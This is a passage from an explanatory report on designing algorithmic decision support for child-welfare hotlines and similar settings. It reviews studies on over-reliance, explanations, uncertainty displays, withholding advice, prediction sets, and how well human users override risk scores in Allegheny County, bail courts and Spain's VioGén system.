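Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Figures derived from the table suggest that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, so people probably rejected some good advice as well. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one an agency should use.

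People also found the forced versions more complex, and the designs with which they best resisted wrong advice tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. The benefit was uneven on one measure. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole task right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which may be chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove.

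The extra time is often manageable. A 30-second wait on each of 250 calls takes about two hours a week. A bigger risk is that busy staff will type anything as a first answer just to see the score.

Later studies have been mixed:

- *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested forcing with language models, for example by adding disclaimers and removing direct answers. People followed less wrong advice but also used less of the good advice.
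- In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document and write a reply. Those who wrote their own reply first used less of the AI's text, but this didn't bring the benefit that Buçinca and colleagues had found. The study recommends forcing only where the AI isn't highly confident.
- *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports less over-reliance when people got only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

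None of these tasks is much like deciding about a family. An agency that wants to try forcing should probably limit it to cases where the tool is often wrong and a mistake would do serious harm.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

In the meal experiment, the AI's explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Few users noticed the mistake, although they could have seen it by comparing the list with the photograph. This result is discouraging for the many developers who hope that giving reasons will let users recognise bad advice.

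In a more recent study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

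Their other figures give little support to that conclusion. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it 30 per cent of the time if they saw step-by-step reasons, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasons, in 80 per cent of cases instead of 75. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a regression that allowed for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues used only cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. With step-by-step reasons the model was wrong in only four cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice. The reasons do seem to have made radiologists more accurate, but perhaps mostly because the advice was better and radiologists were more willing to accept it.

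Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 lay people whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither. The groups used wrong verdicts 39, 32 and 36 per cent of the time respectively, which was not a significant difference. But people opened every document less often when given explanations, 55 to 57 per cent of the time compared with 83 per cent without them.

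The explanations partly replaced checking without making people noticeably better or worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think access to the evidence may have prevented the over-reliance that explanations caused in earlier studies, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group had the evidence. It does show how much convenience matters. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28 per cent did so in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other sites.

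An explanation makes checking easier when it points to something the user already knows or can look up with less work than assessing the whole case again. If a screener reads "The score is high partly because of the father's jail booking in March 2023", she can open the record and notice that it belongs to another man with the same name. "The family has a pattern of involvement with services" sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to check. Spitzer and colleagues also warn that a language model's reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found explanations can raise clinicians' trust even in incorrect recommendations.

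The effect of AI explanations also depends on what the user knows. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis, published in August 2026, in which explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently. A new screener reading reasons drawn from psychiatric records may be more like a lay person than a clinician.

### Showing uncertainty

A screener who sees a risk of 27 per cent can't tell whether the estimate comes from thousands of similar families or a handful. Showing the effective sample size that Thomassen and colleagues propose, in a line such as "based on about 35 similar families", would be a useful warning. Users don't seem to be cautious enough on their own. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5 per cent of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40 per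 cent when it didn't, but their confidence didn't follow the system's accuracy.

It is less clear whether displaying uncertainty helps. In one version of the meal experiment, people who saw a message with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* finds that highlighting the words a language model was least certain about could reduce over-reliance, but warns that it may also discourage people from using the model at all.

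People can also be influenced by confidence figures that are uninformative. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level, so the stated certainty didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, but participants couldn't have known that. Before an agency displays confidence figures, it should check on past cases that they are well calibrated.

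### When silence beats advice

All these designs still give advice in every case. Suppose a hotline receives 200 calls, 100 about families with no history in its databases and 100 about families with long files. On the calls about families with no history, a screener alone would be right 80 times and the algorithm 70, because she has the caller's account. On the calls about families with long files, she would be right 68 times and the algorithm 84. When the two disagree, she follows the algorithm's advice half the time, whether or not it is right.

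| Correct decisions | No history (100 calls) | Long file (100 calls) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 80 | 68 | 148 |
| Algorithm alone | 70 | 84 | 154 |
| Screener with advice on every call | 75 | 76 | 151 |
| Screener with advice on long files only | 80 | 76 | 156 |

Advice on every call slightly raises the screener's total of correct decisions, from 148 to 151, but lowers it on calls about families with no history. An evaluation of the totals alone would miss this harm. On 20 of these calls only the screener is right, and on 10 only the algorithm is. If she defers to the algorithm half the time, she loses ten correct decisions and gains five. Advice on these calls would help only if she were more than twice as likely to defer when the algorithm was right as when it was wrong.

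Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Let *p* be the chance that the user accepts advice that contradicts her, *e*<sub>u</sub> her error rate without advice, and *e*<sub>m</sub> the model's. Contradicting her is worthwhile if

*p*(*e*<sub>u</sub> − *e*<sub>m</sub>) > *α*,

where *α* is the cost of the time and effort she spends on the disagreement, measured in wrong decisions. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.05 for families with no history and 0.5 × (0.32 − 0.16) = 0.08 for long files. Their algorithm also withholds advice that the user will probably reject. They tested it only with simulated users, whose behaviour is easier to predict than a screener's.

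### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is an older and simpler approach. A developer uses past cases to estimate how often the model and people err on each kind of case. The algorithm then decides the cases on which it is expected to do better and leaves the rest to a person. In the example, the algorithm would decide the long files and the screener would decide the others, giving 164 correct decisions. That is more than in any row of the table, but nobody would review the decision for half the families, so this is no longer decision support. Selective labels also make it hard to estimate people's error rates at a hotline.

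If a person must make every decision, the developer can turn the algorithm's decisions into recommendations and give none in the cases the algorithm would not decide. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows that this is the best design if users follow every recommendation and decide as well as before when they get none. Because users don't reliably follow recommendations, McLaughlin and Spiess base the design on how people respond. For each kind of case, the developer asks what the user would decide without a recommendation and whether she would follow one. The developer then judges the recommendation only by the decisions it would change.

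They tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people, who each decided on 25 invented applicants. Participants saw the job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Without advice, people were right 69.5 per cent of the time. An algorithm that recommended the likelier answer for each personality type raised this to 76.2 per cent, about what the algorithm could have achieved alone.

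Another version ignored the engineers when forming its advice, because participants already knew to hire them. This changed the recommendation for one of the five personality types, from "hire" to "don't hire". The new advice was wrong for engineers of that type, but participants often overrode advice about engineers, and 81.6 per cent of all decisions were correct. So advice aimed at the decisions people were unsure about helped more than the most accurate advice.

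Two further versions gave no recommendation for some personality types, with results of 78.8 and 80.1 per cent. Withholding recommendations therefore does not explain why the best design worked. The participants also knew exactly how jobs, personality types and quality were related, but no screener has that kind of knowledge about families.

A missing recommendation can also mislead if a screener takes it as a sign of low risk. The display should give the reason, for example "No recommendation: too few similar families in the records". McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen's finding that withholding some advice made people rely more on the rest. That added reliance is useful only if the advice people do receive is good.

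### Prediction sets

When there are more than two possible answers, the software can show a prediction set, which is a list whose length depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis on the list for 90 per cent of patients. It takes the records of 1,000 past patients that it didn't use to train the model and looks up the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. If the 100th lowest of these probabilities is 0.08, the software lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08. One patient might get only "pneumonia", and another a list of three diseases.

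The 90 per cent holds on average if new patients resemble the old ones, but it can be much lower for a small group. For a yes-or-no decision, a set that contains both answers amounts to no recommendation.

Lists can also mislead. When the first diagnosis on Spitzer and colleagues' list of five was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time, far more often than when they were shown a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so doctors stop considering others. The list always had five entries, so its length did not reflect the model's uncertainty, and a true prediction set might do better. Treatment differs from diagnosis because several options may be acceptable. RheumNow's *Can EMR treatment suggestions improve decision making* reports a trial in which 62 per cent of physicians chose an alternative treatment when the software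 offered two or more, compared with 44 per cent when it offered one. Offering more than two made no further difference.

### Choosing a design

An agency can combine several of these designs, but it should decide in advance what would make it drop each one.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Quick to use; applies the agency's threshold | Staff say in confidence that they follow advice they think is wrong |
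| Score or frequency | Leaves the weighing of harms to the user | Users ignore everything but the extremes |
| Facts only | Gives no answer to anchor on | Users do worse than the formula on the same closed cases |
| Advice first | Better diagnoses and next steps in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI was stronger than the doctors | Users repeat the tool's errors more often than colleagues who didn't see its advice |
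| Own judgment first | Captures what the user knows and the model doesn't | First answers take two seconds, or final answers never differ from them |
| Waiting or asking for advice | People followed less wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment | Users reject more good advice, or stop asking |
| Reasons | Can point to a fact the user can check | Users open fewer records and catch no more errors |
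| Stated uncertainty | Warns of thin records | Answers marked as certain are often wrong |
| Advice in some cases only | Avoids harm where users do better alone | Users treat silence as a sign of low risk |
| Prediction set | Its length shows how uncertain the model is | Users always pick the first entry, or the right answer is often missing for one group |

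## Whether users' corrections improve decisions

Users who correct an algorithm catch some of its mistakes but also undo some of its good recommendations. Suppose an algorithm gets 850 of 1,000 cases right, and users override it in 100 cases, fixing 40 errors and turning 60 correct recommendations into mistakes. The number of correct decisions then falls to 830, and accuracy drops from 85 to 83 per cent.

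These users have information the algorithm lacks. The algorithm is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, so if they had picked the 100 cases at random, only about 15 overrides would have corrected an error. Their overrides correct errors almost three times as often as that but still lower accuracy, because overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

### When some errors cost more

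Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless investigation. By the earlier rule, and again assuming that an investigation ends the danger, adding an investigation is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. Cancelling one is worthwhile only if the chance is below that, so users have to be right about more than ten of every eleven investigations they cancel.

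The 100 overrides might break down like this, with costs and benefits measured in needless investigations:

| Override | Cases | Right | Wrong | Effect on accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an investigation | 60 | 12 | 48 | −36 cases | 120 − 48 = 72 |
| Cancels an investigation | 40 | 28 | 12 | +16 cases | 28 − 120 = −92 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 cases | −20 |

When users override the algorithm to add an investigation, they are right only one time in five, but these overrides are worthwhile because they find 12 children in danger. Cancelling an investigation is the right decision 70 per cent of the time but still does more harm than good overall, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would mistakenly encourage users to cancel investigations rather than add them.

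If a screener worries more about missing harm than the county does, she will add visits that the county counts as mistakes, even if she judges every family's risk perfectly. A fair test of overrides has to separate this difference in priorities from poor judgment about risk.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that users can resist an algorithm's errors comes from a software fault at Allegheny County's hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff respond when they see the wrong score for a real child. Researchers could not ethically show staff wrong scores on purpose.

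The first version of the county's tool, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, combined the foster-care model with a second model that predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county closed the call. Both models scored every child on a call, and the screen showed the highest score. If any child had a foster-care score of 18 or more, the call also got a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

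The software sometimes retrieved a zero from the county's databases when the true value was higher, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. After the county discovered and disclosed this fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff had seen with the scores that the correct inputs would have produced. Most pairs were equal or close, but a few differed by more than 12 points. The researchers left out calls without a score, calls that the law requires the county to investigate, and calls about families with an open investigation. That left 11,802 referrals (reports about one or more children) in which staff could decide whether to investigate.

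The tool clearly influenced staff. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But staff followed wrong scores less readily than right ones. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals labelled mandatory, compared with 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others.

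These extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others. Caseworkers in Allegheny never see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly.

Staff were well placed to notice errors in the score because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in the county's databases. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether an explanation of the score would have helped. A list of the inputs might have revealed the false zeros, or staff might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

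The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered, or even whether staff realised that a score was wrong. The errors also weren't random. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that they could partly predict the error in a score from other data about the case. Calls whose scores were too low may have sounded more alarming. If so, a screener who ignored a score of 12 and listened to the caller would produce the same pattern without detecting any fault.

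The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. In the later paper, only 41 referrals carried the mandatory label by mistake. If the group was about that small in the first study, the 57 per cent figure has a margin of error of around 15 points, and staff may have treated these referrals no differently from other mandatory ones. In the later paper, staff were somewhat more likely to investigate a referral with a mistaken label than a similar one without it, and these investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. This may even point to automation bias, but with only 41 referrals it may be chance.

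The "correct" score is also only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about the family. Staff made up for a broken data feed by moving closer to that score. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that they can improve on the model when its inputs are right.

### Bail judges who override a working algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides of an algorithm that worked normally, using 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per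 cent of the recommendations to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 10 per cent did better.

The study measured the quality of judges' decisions by the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest. It compared each judge's rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release more people will match the algorithm at her own release rate, so her leniency doesn't count as a mistake.

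The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and no one can observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. This is the problem of selective labels. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges within a shift. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80 per cent and sees a misconduct rate of 12 per cent among those released. Another releases 90 per cent and sees a rate of 13 per cent. If this trend is linear, a judge who released all of them would see 14 per cent. An algorithm that released exactly the defendants below this score would have the same rate. Repeating the calculation for other cut-off scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

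In the real data, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent. If the algorithm had released the roughly 80 per cent of defendants it rated safest, the misconduct rate would have been an estimated 13.8 per cent. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate.

If the court had released everybody, the estimated rate of incidents among released defendants would have been 14.7 per cent. Releasing defendants at random would have given about the same rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 per cent of judges had a higher rate, and write that most judges could have done better by flipping a coin. This claim is less certain than the main one, because its margin of error runs from about 41 to 97 per cent of judges. Releasing everybody would have lowered the rate among released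 defendants but increased the number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

Both claims depend on extending the line to people whom judges jailed. Without the nearly random assignment of cases, the data would be compatible with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more minor misconduct in order to prevent serious crime.

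The finding is convincing for this court but may not apply to a hotline. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and the law told them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A hotline screener has spoken to the caller and has several goals. The study also compares judges who had the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show how the same judges would have done without the algorithm.

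### Effects on racial disparities

An algorithm that would widen a racial gap if it decided alone may do less harm when users can override it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

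The county then sent the team corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. Fogliato and colleagues also made the comparison, but they let the hypothetical tool investigate only as many referrals as staff did. They compared referrals that included a Black child with all others. The gaps below are in percentage points:

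| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Tool alone | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 15 | 9 |

The fall from 20 to 9 is therefore relative to a policy the county never adopted. The last two analyses show little change from the period before the tool. But Rittenhouse, who tried to separate the tool's effect from other changes, found that it narrowed the gap. Two of the tool's developers co-authored an earlier version of her paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

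A narrower gap also doesn't prove that staff overrode the right scores. If they had reversed the tool's recommendation for a random fifth of all children, the share investigated would have fallen from 71 to 63 per cent for Black children and stayed at about 51 per cent for white children. The gap would have shrunk from 20 to 12 points, even though staff had used no information about the families.

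Staff gave reasons for departing from the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, quotes one worker as saying that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This is reasonable for many families but could be wrong for some, since an old record may still help predict harm.

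The team's accuracy figures don't settle whether staff's corrections improve decisions. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff with the tool for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. They also point out that staff aren't trying to predict the same thing as the tool, and that the county's decisions affect the outcomes used to measure accuracy.

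Judges' discretion seems to have made racial disparities in Kentucky bail decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both describe a 2019 paper by Albright on these decisions. The racial gap was wider than before judges had the algorithm, and wider than it would have been if they had followed every recommendation. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the algorithm more often. Judges also overrode ratings of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

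A lenient recommendation can help a defendant more than a prediction alone does. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, explains that judges' decisions changed even though the predictions did not. If judges override lenient recommendations more often for one group, that group benefits less from them.

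Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores in Virginia sentencing. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. Racial gaps seem to have grown in the courts that used the score most. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, because courts have traditionally treated the young as less culpable. Many of these overrides were mistaken as predictions of reoffending, but a judge could still defend the sentences because judges may pursue several aims at once.

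How human review affects a racial gap depends largely on which recommendations users override. Allegheny's staff closed many referrals with high scores, and Black children had more of those. Kentucky's judges rejected many ratings of low and moderate risk, and did so more often when the defendant was Black. An agency can't assume that human review will narrow a gap just because it did elsewhere.

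### What college advisers knew

A user's private information can also help her decide how to help someone the algorithm has flagged. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines this at Georgia State University, which took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising. An early-warning algorithm rated students' academic risk, and advisers met the students and decided how to help. Of the 1,037 Georgia State students in the trial, 520 worked with specially trained advisers. These students earned better grades, and their six-year graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating institutions where the programme had significant benefits.

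The advisers recorded what they did in 5,269 meetings, using a list of 20 interventions such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to an instructor. To find out whether the advisers used information that the algorithm lacked, Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and test scores. If advisers had chosen among these students at random and the intervention had no effect, those who received it should have done about as well afterwards as those who didn't. For five interventions, the results differed significantly. These five accounted for about two-thirds of all the advisers' interventions, and Schechtman and colleagues call them plausibly "expertly targeted".

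The advisers' comments fit this interpretation, since they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. But an intervention can pass the test without any expert judgment. Suppose an adviser flips a coin to decide which of 20 similar students to send to an instructor, and the visits help. The students she sends will do better than the others, although she chose them at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't rule this out. If they tested all 20 interventions at the usual 5 per cent level, about one would also have passed by chance. They also didn't have the algorithm's past risk scores, so they couldn't check whether advisers did better than the scores the university actually used.

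The trial shows that the programme as a whole helped students at Georgia State, and the advisers' knowledge was probably part of the reason. A hotline screener's private information may be more useful for choosing what help to suggest than for overriding the score. A screener who knows that a grandmother has just moved in may not improve much on the predicted risk, but she can suggest help that involves the grandmother.

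### Why some users correct well

The more accurate bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants with similar criminal records. The difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The less accurate judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

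Private information therefore helps only if it is relevant and the user gives it roughly the right weight. A tool may also prompt users to look for such information. *Better Together* (2025) reports that in the Colorado trial, caseworkers with access to the score talked more about topics that complemented the tool's inputs, and fewer children came to harm.

It is hard to predict who will correct an algorithm well. Years of experience, gender and political affiliation didn't predict which judges were more accurate, though former police officers were less likely to be among the more accurate judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges weren't only luck. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10 per cent and let only them override the algorithm.

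Access to the original records matters most when the algorithm has the wrong facts. Suppose that 20 of the 100 overrides in the opening example concern cases with faulty inputs, and that users are right in 16 of those but only 24 of the other 80. If they had overridden the algorithm only in the 20 cases with faulty inputs, the number of correct decisions would have risen from 850 to 862 instead of falling to 830. The Allegheny and bail studies are compatible for much the same reason. People may be good at noticing that a family's history is missing but poor at improving on a score that already includes it.

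*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Newer staff may therefore make fewer needless overrides, but they may also be slower to notice when the scores are wrong. A county with high turnover will eventually have no staff who learned the job without scores.

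Users can also overreact to a single dramatic case. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. Yet judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. The drop came almost entirely from the less accurate judges. Rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

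Public pressure can also lead judges to override algorithms less often without necessarily improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

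Better feedback might help, but none of these studies tested it. Judges and screeners don't see many outcomes because of selective labels, and they would learn slowly even from complete feedback. Suppose a screener closes 20 high-scoring calls a year, each with a 1 in 11 chance of harm, the break-even point. On average, about two of those children would be harmed each year, but in roughly one year in seven none would be, and she might conclude that her overrides were safe. An agency that pools the results of all its staff's overrides will find out much sooner whether staff are closing the wrong calls.

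## Designing how users correct the algorithm

An agency that lets its staff correct an algorithm has to decide who may make corrections and whether they can change only the score or also the data behind it. If a screener lowers a score because the software used another man's jail booking, she may make the right decision on this call, but the booking stays in the file and will raise the score on the next call too.

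### Where a correction can enter

She could instead correct the record and let the software recalculate the score. Users can make corrections at five points, each suited to different errors.

| Place | Errors it can repair | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A wrong or missing fact | A fact for which the model has no field; a badly chosen weight |
| Score | An unusual fact about one case | The same error in the next case |
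| Recommended action | An action that doesn't suit this family, although the predicted risk is right | A wrong record or prediction, which later users will see again |
| Combination of both judgments by formula | Ordinary errors of the model and the user, if they tend to err on different cases | A wrong fact that both relied on; a rare but decisive fact |
| The model itself | An error that recurs across many cases; a poor target | One person's unusual circumstances |

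Correcting an input is usually best when it is possible. A colleague can check the change against a document, the model applies the same weights as before, and the next user sees the right fact. But this doesn't help when the model has no field for the relevant fact, such as a grandmother having moved in last week.

The screener then has to change either the score or the action. Changing the score means she thinks the danger is lower than the model predicts. She may instead accept the prediction and change only the action because she thinks a visit wouldn't help, as with the family whose danger came from a violent former partner. If the screen has a single override button for both changes, nobody can later tell which she meant.

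### Who may override, and in which direction

The bail study found no reliable way to identify the best judges, so it would be hard to reserve overrides for people who are good at them. It is easier to establish who has information that the model lacks. An officer who took a statement or visited a home has such information. That is a reason to let her override the model based on what she learned there, but not because she disagrees with how it weighs a ten-year-old conviction.

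Spain's VioGén system has clear rules on who may override it and in which direction. Police have used it since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will again be violent towards his partner or former partner. There are 111,166 active and supervised cases, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026). The current rules come from the interior ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. The officer who handles the first enquiries fills in a form about the case and tries to check the woman's account against other sources. The software sets the risk at low, medium, high or extreme, and each level brings compulsory protection measures. Specialised officers later repeat the assessment at fixed intervals.

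Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover and think the woman needs more protection. The instruction doesn't authorize them to lower it. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the same restriction in the version that police used until 2024.

Older figures help to explain why. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes a 2016 study that followed 407 cases for three months. Of the 196 women the system had rated at some risk, 17 reported new violence, compared with 3 of the 211 it had rated at no appreciable risk. If officers had lowered some of the 196 ratings at random, they would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, since that share of the women reported no new violence. But they would have taken protection away from women whose risk was six times that of the women rated at no appreciable risk.

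Martínez Garay, who led the evaluation of VioGén at the University of Valencia, thinks this preference for false alarms is acceptable in police work because protecting the woman restricts the accused man very little. She would find it much more questionable if courts used the risk level automatically to impose restrictions on him. A judge may also be looking at a high level that has since fallen, because police send the court the first assessment but later ones only if the level has gone up.

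A rule that allows only upward changes would also be hard to defend at a child protection hotline, where a higher level means an investigator visits the family. For bail, there is a case for the opposite rule, which would let judges override the algorithm to release a defendant but not to jail one.

Even in Spain, the rule disadvantages other women. In July 2022, VioGén had 2,839 officers protecting about 73,000 women, or roughly 26 women each, so an officer who raises one woman's risk level without good reason takes police time away from others.

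An officer who thinks a level is too high can still bring it down by redoing the form with better information. She can do this until the police send their report to the court, which they must do within 72 hours. The ministry encourages this because fewer questions are then answered "not known". But it also lets an officer change her answers until she likes the result. Two officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every question calls for some personal judgment, for example on whether a man is excessively jealous. A strict rule on overrides achieves little if officers have this much freedom in their answers.

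Officers rarely seem to raise the level. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic level in about 95 per cent of cases. *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) also describes heavy reliance on the system. The 95 per cent figure predates the current protocol, and it probably overstates how often officers agree with the software, because those who think the level is too high also leave it unchanged.

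### How large a correction may be

Probation officers who score offenders on a standard form can often move a person to a higher or lower risk category afterwards, but the results have been poor. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found in Ontario that these overrides made the form's predictions less accurate, especially for people convicted of sexual offences. Guay and Parent (2018) reached a similar conclusion in Quebec. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found that overrides did not improve prediction for people under federal supervision in the United States.

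Some of this may come from a difference in aims. The forms are mostly designed to predict any new offence, while an officer who moves a sex offender up a category may be thinking of another sexual offence, which is less likely but worse. Closer supervision may also prevent some of the offences that would have proved the officer right. Still, the results were much the same in three correctional systems, which is a good reason to limit overrides.

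Users may be willing to use an algorithm even if they can adjust its forecasts only slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 pupils in a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32 per cent when they had to use its forecasts unchanged and 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people online, the option to adjust raised the share from 47 to 70 per cent, with no clear difference between limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles.

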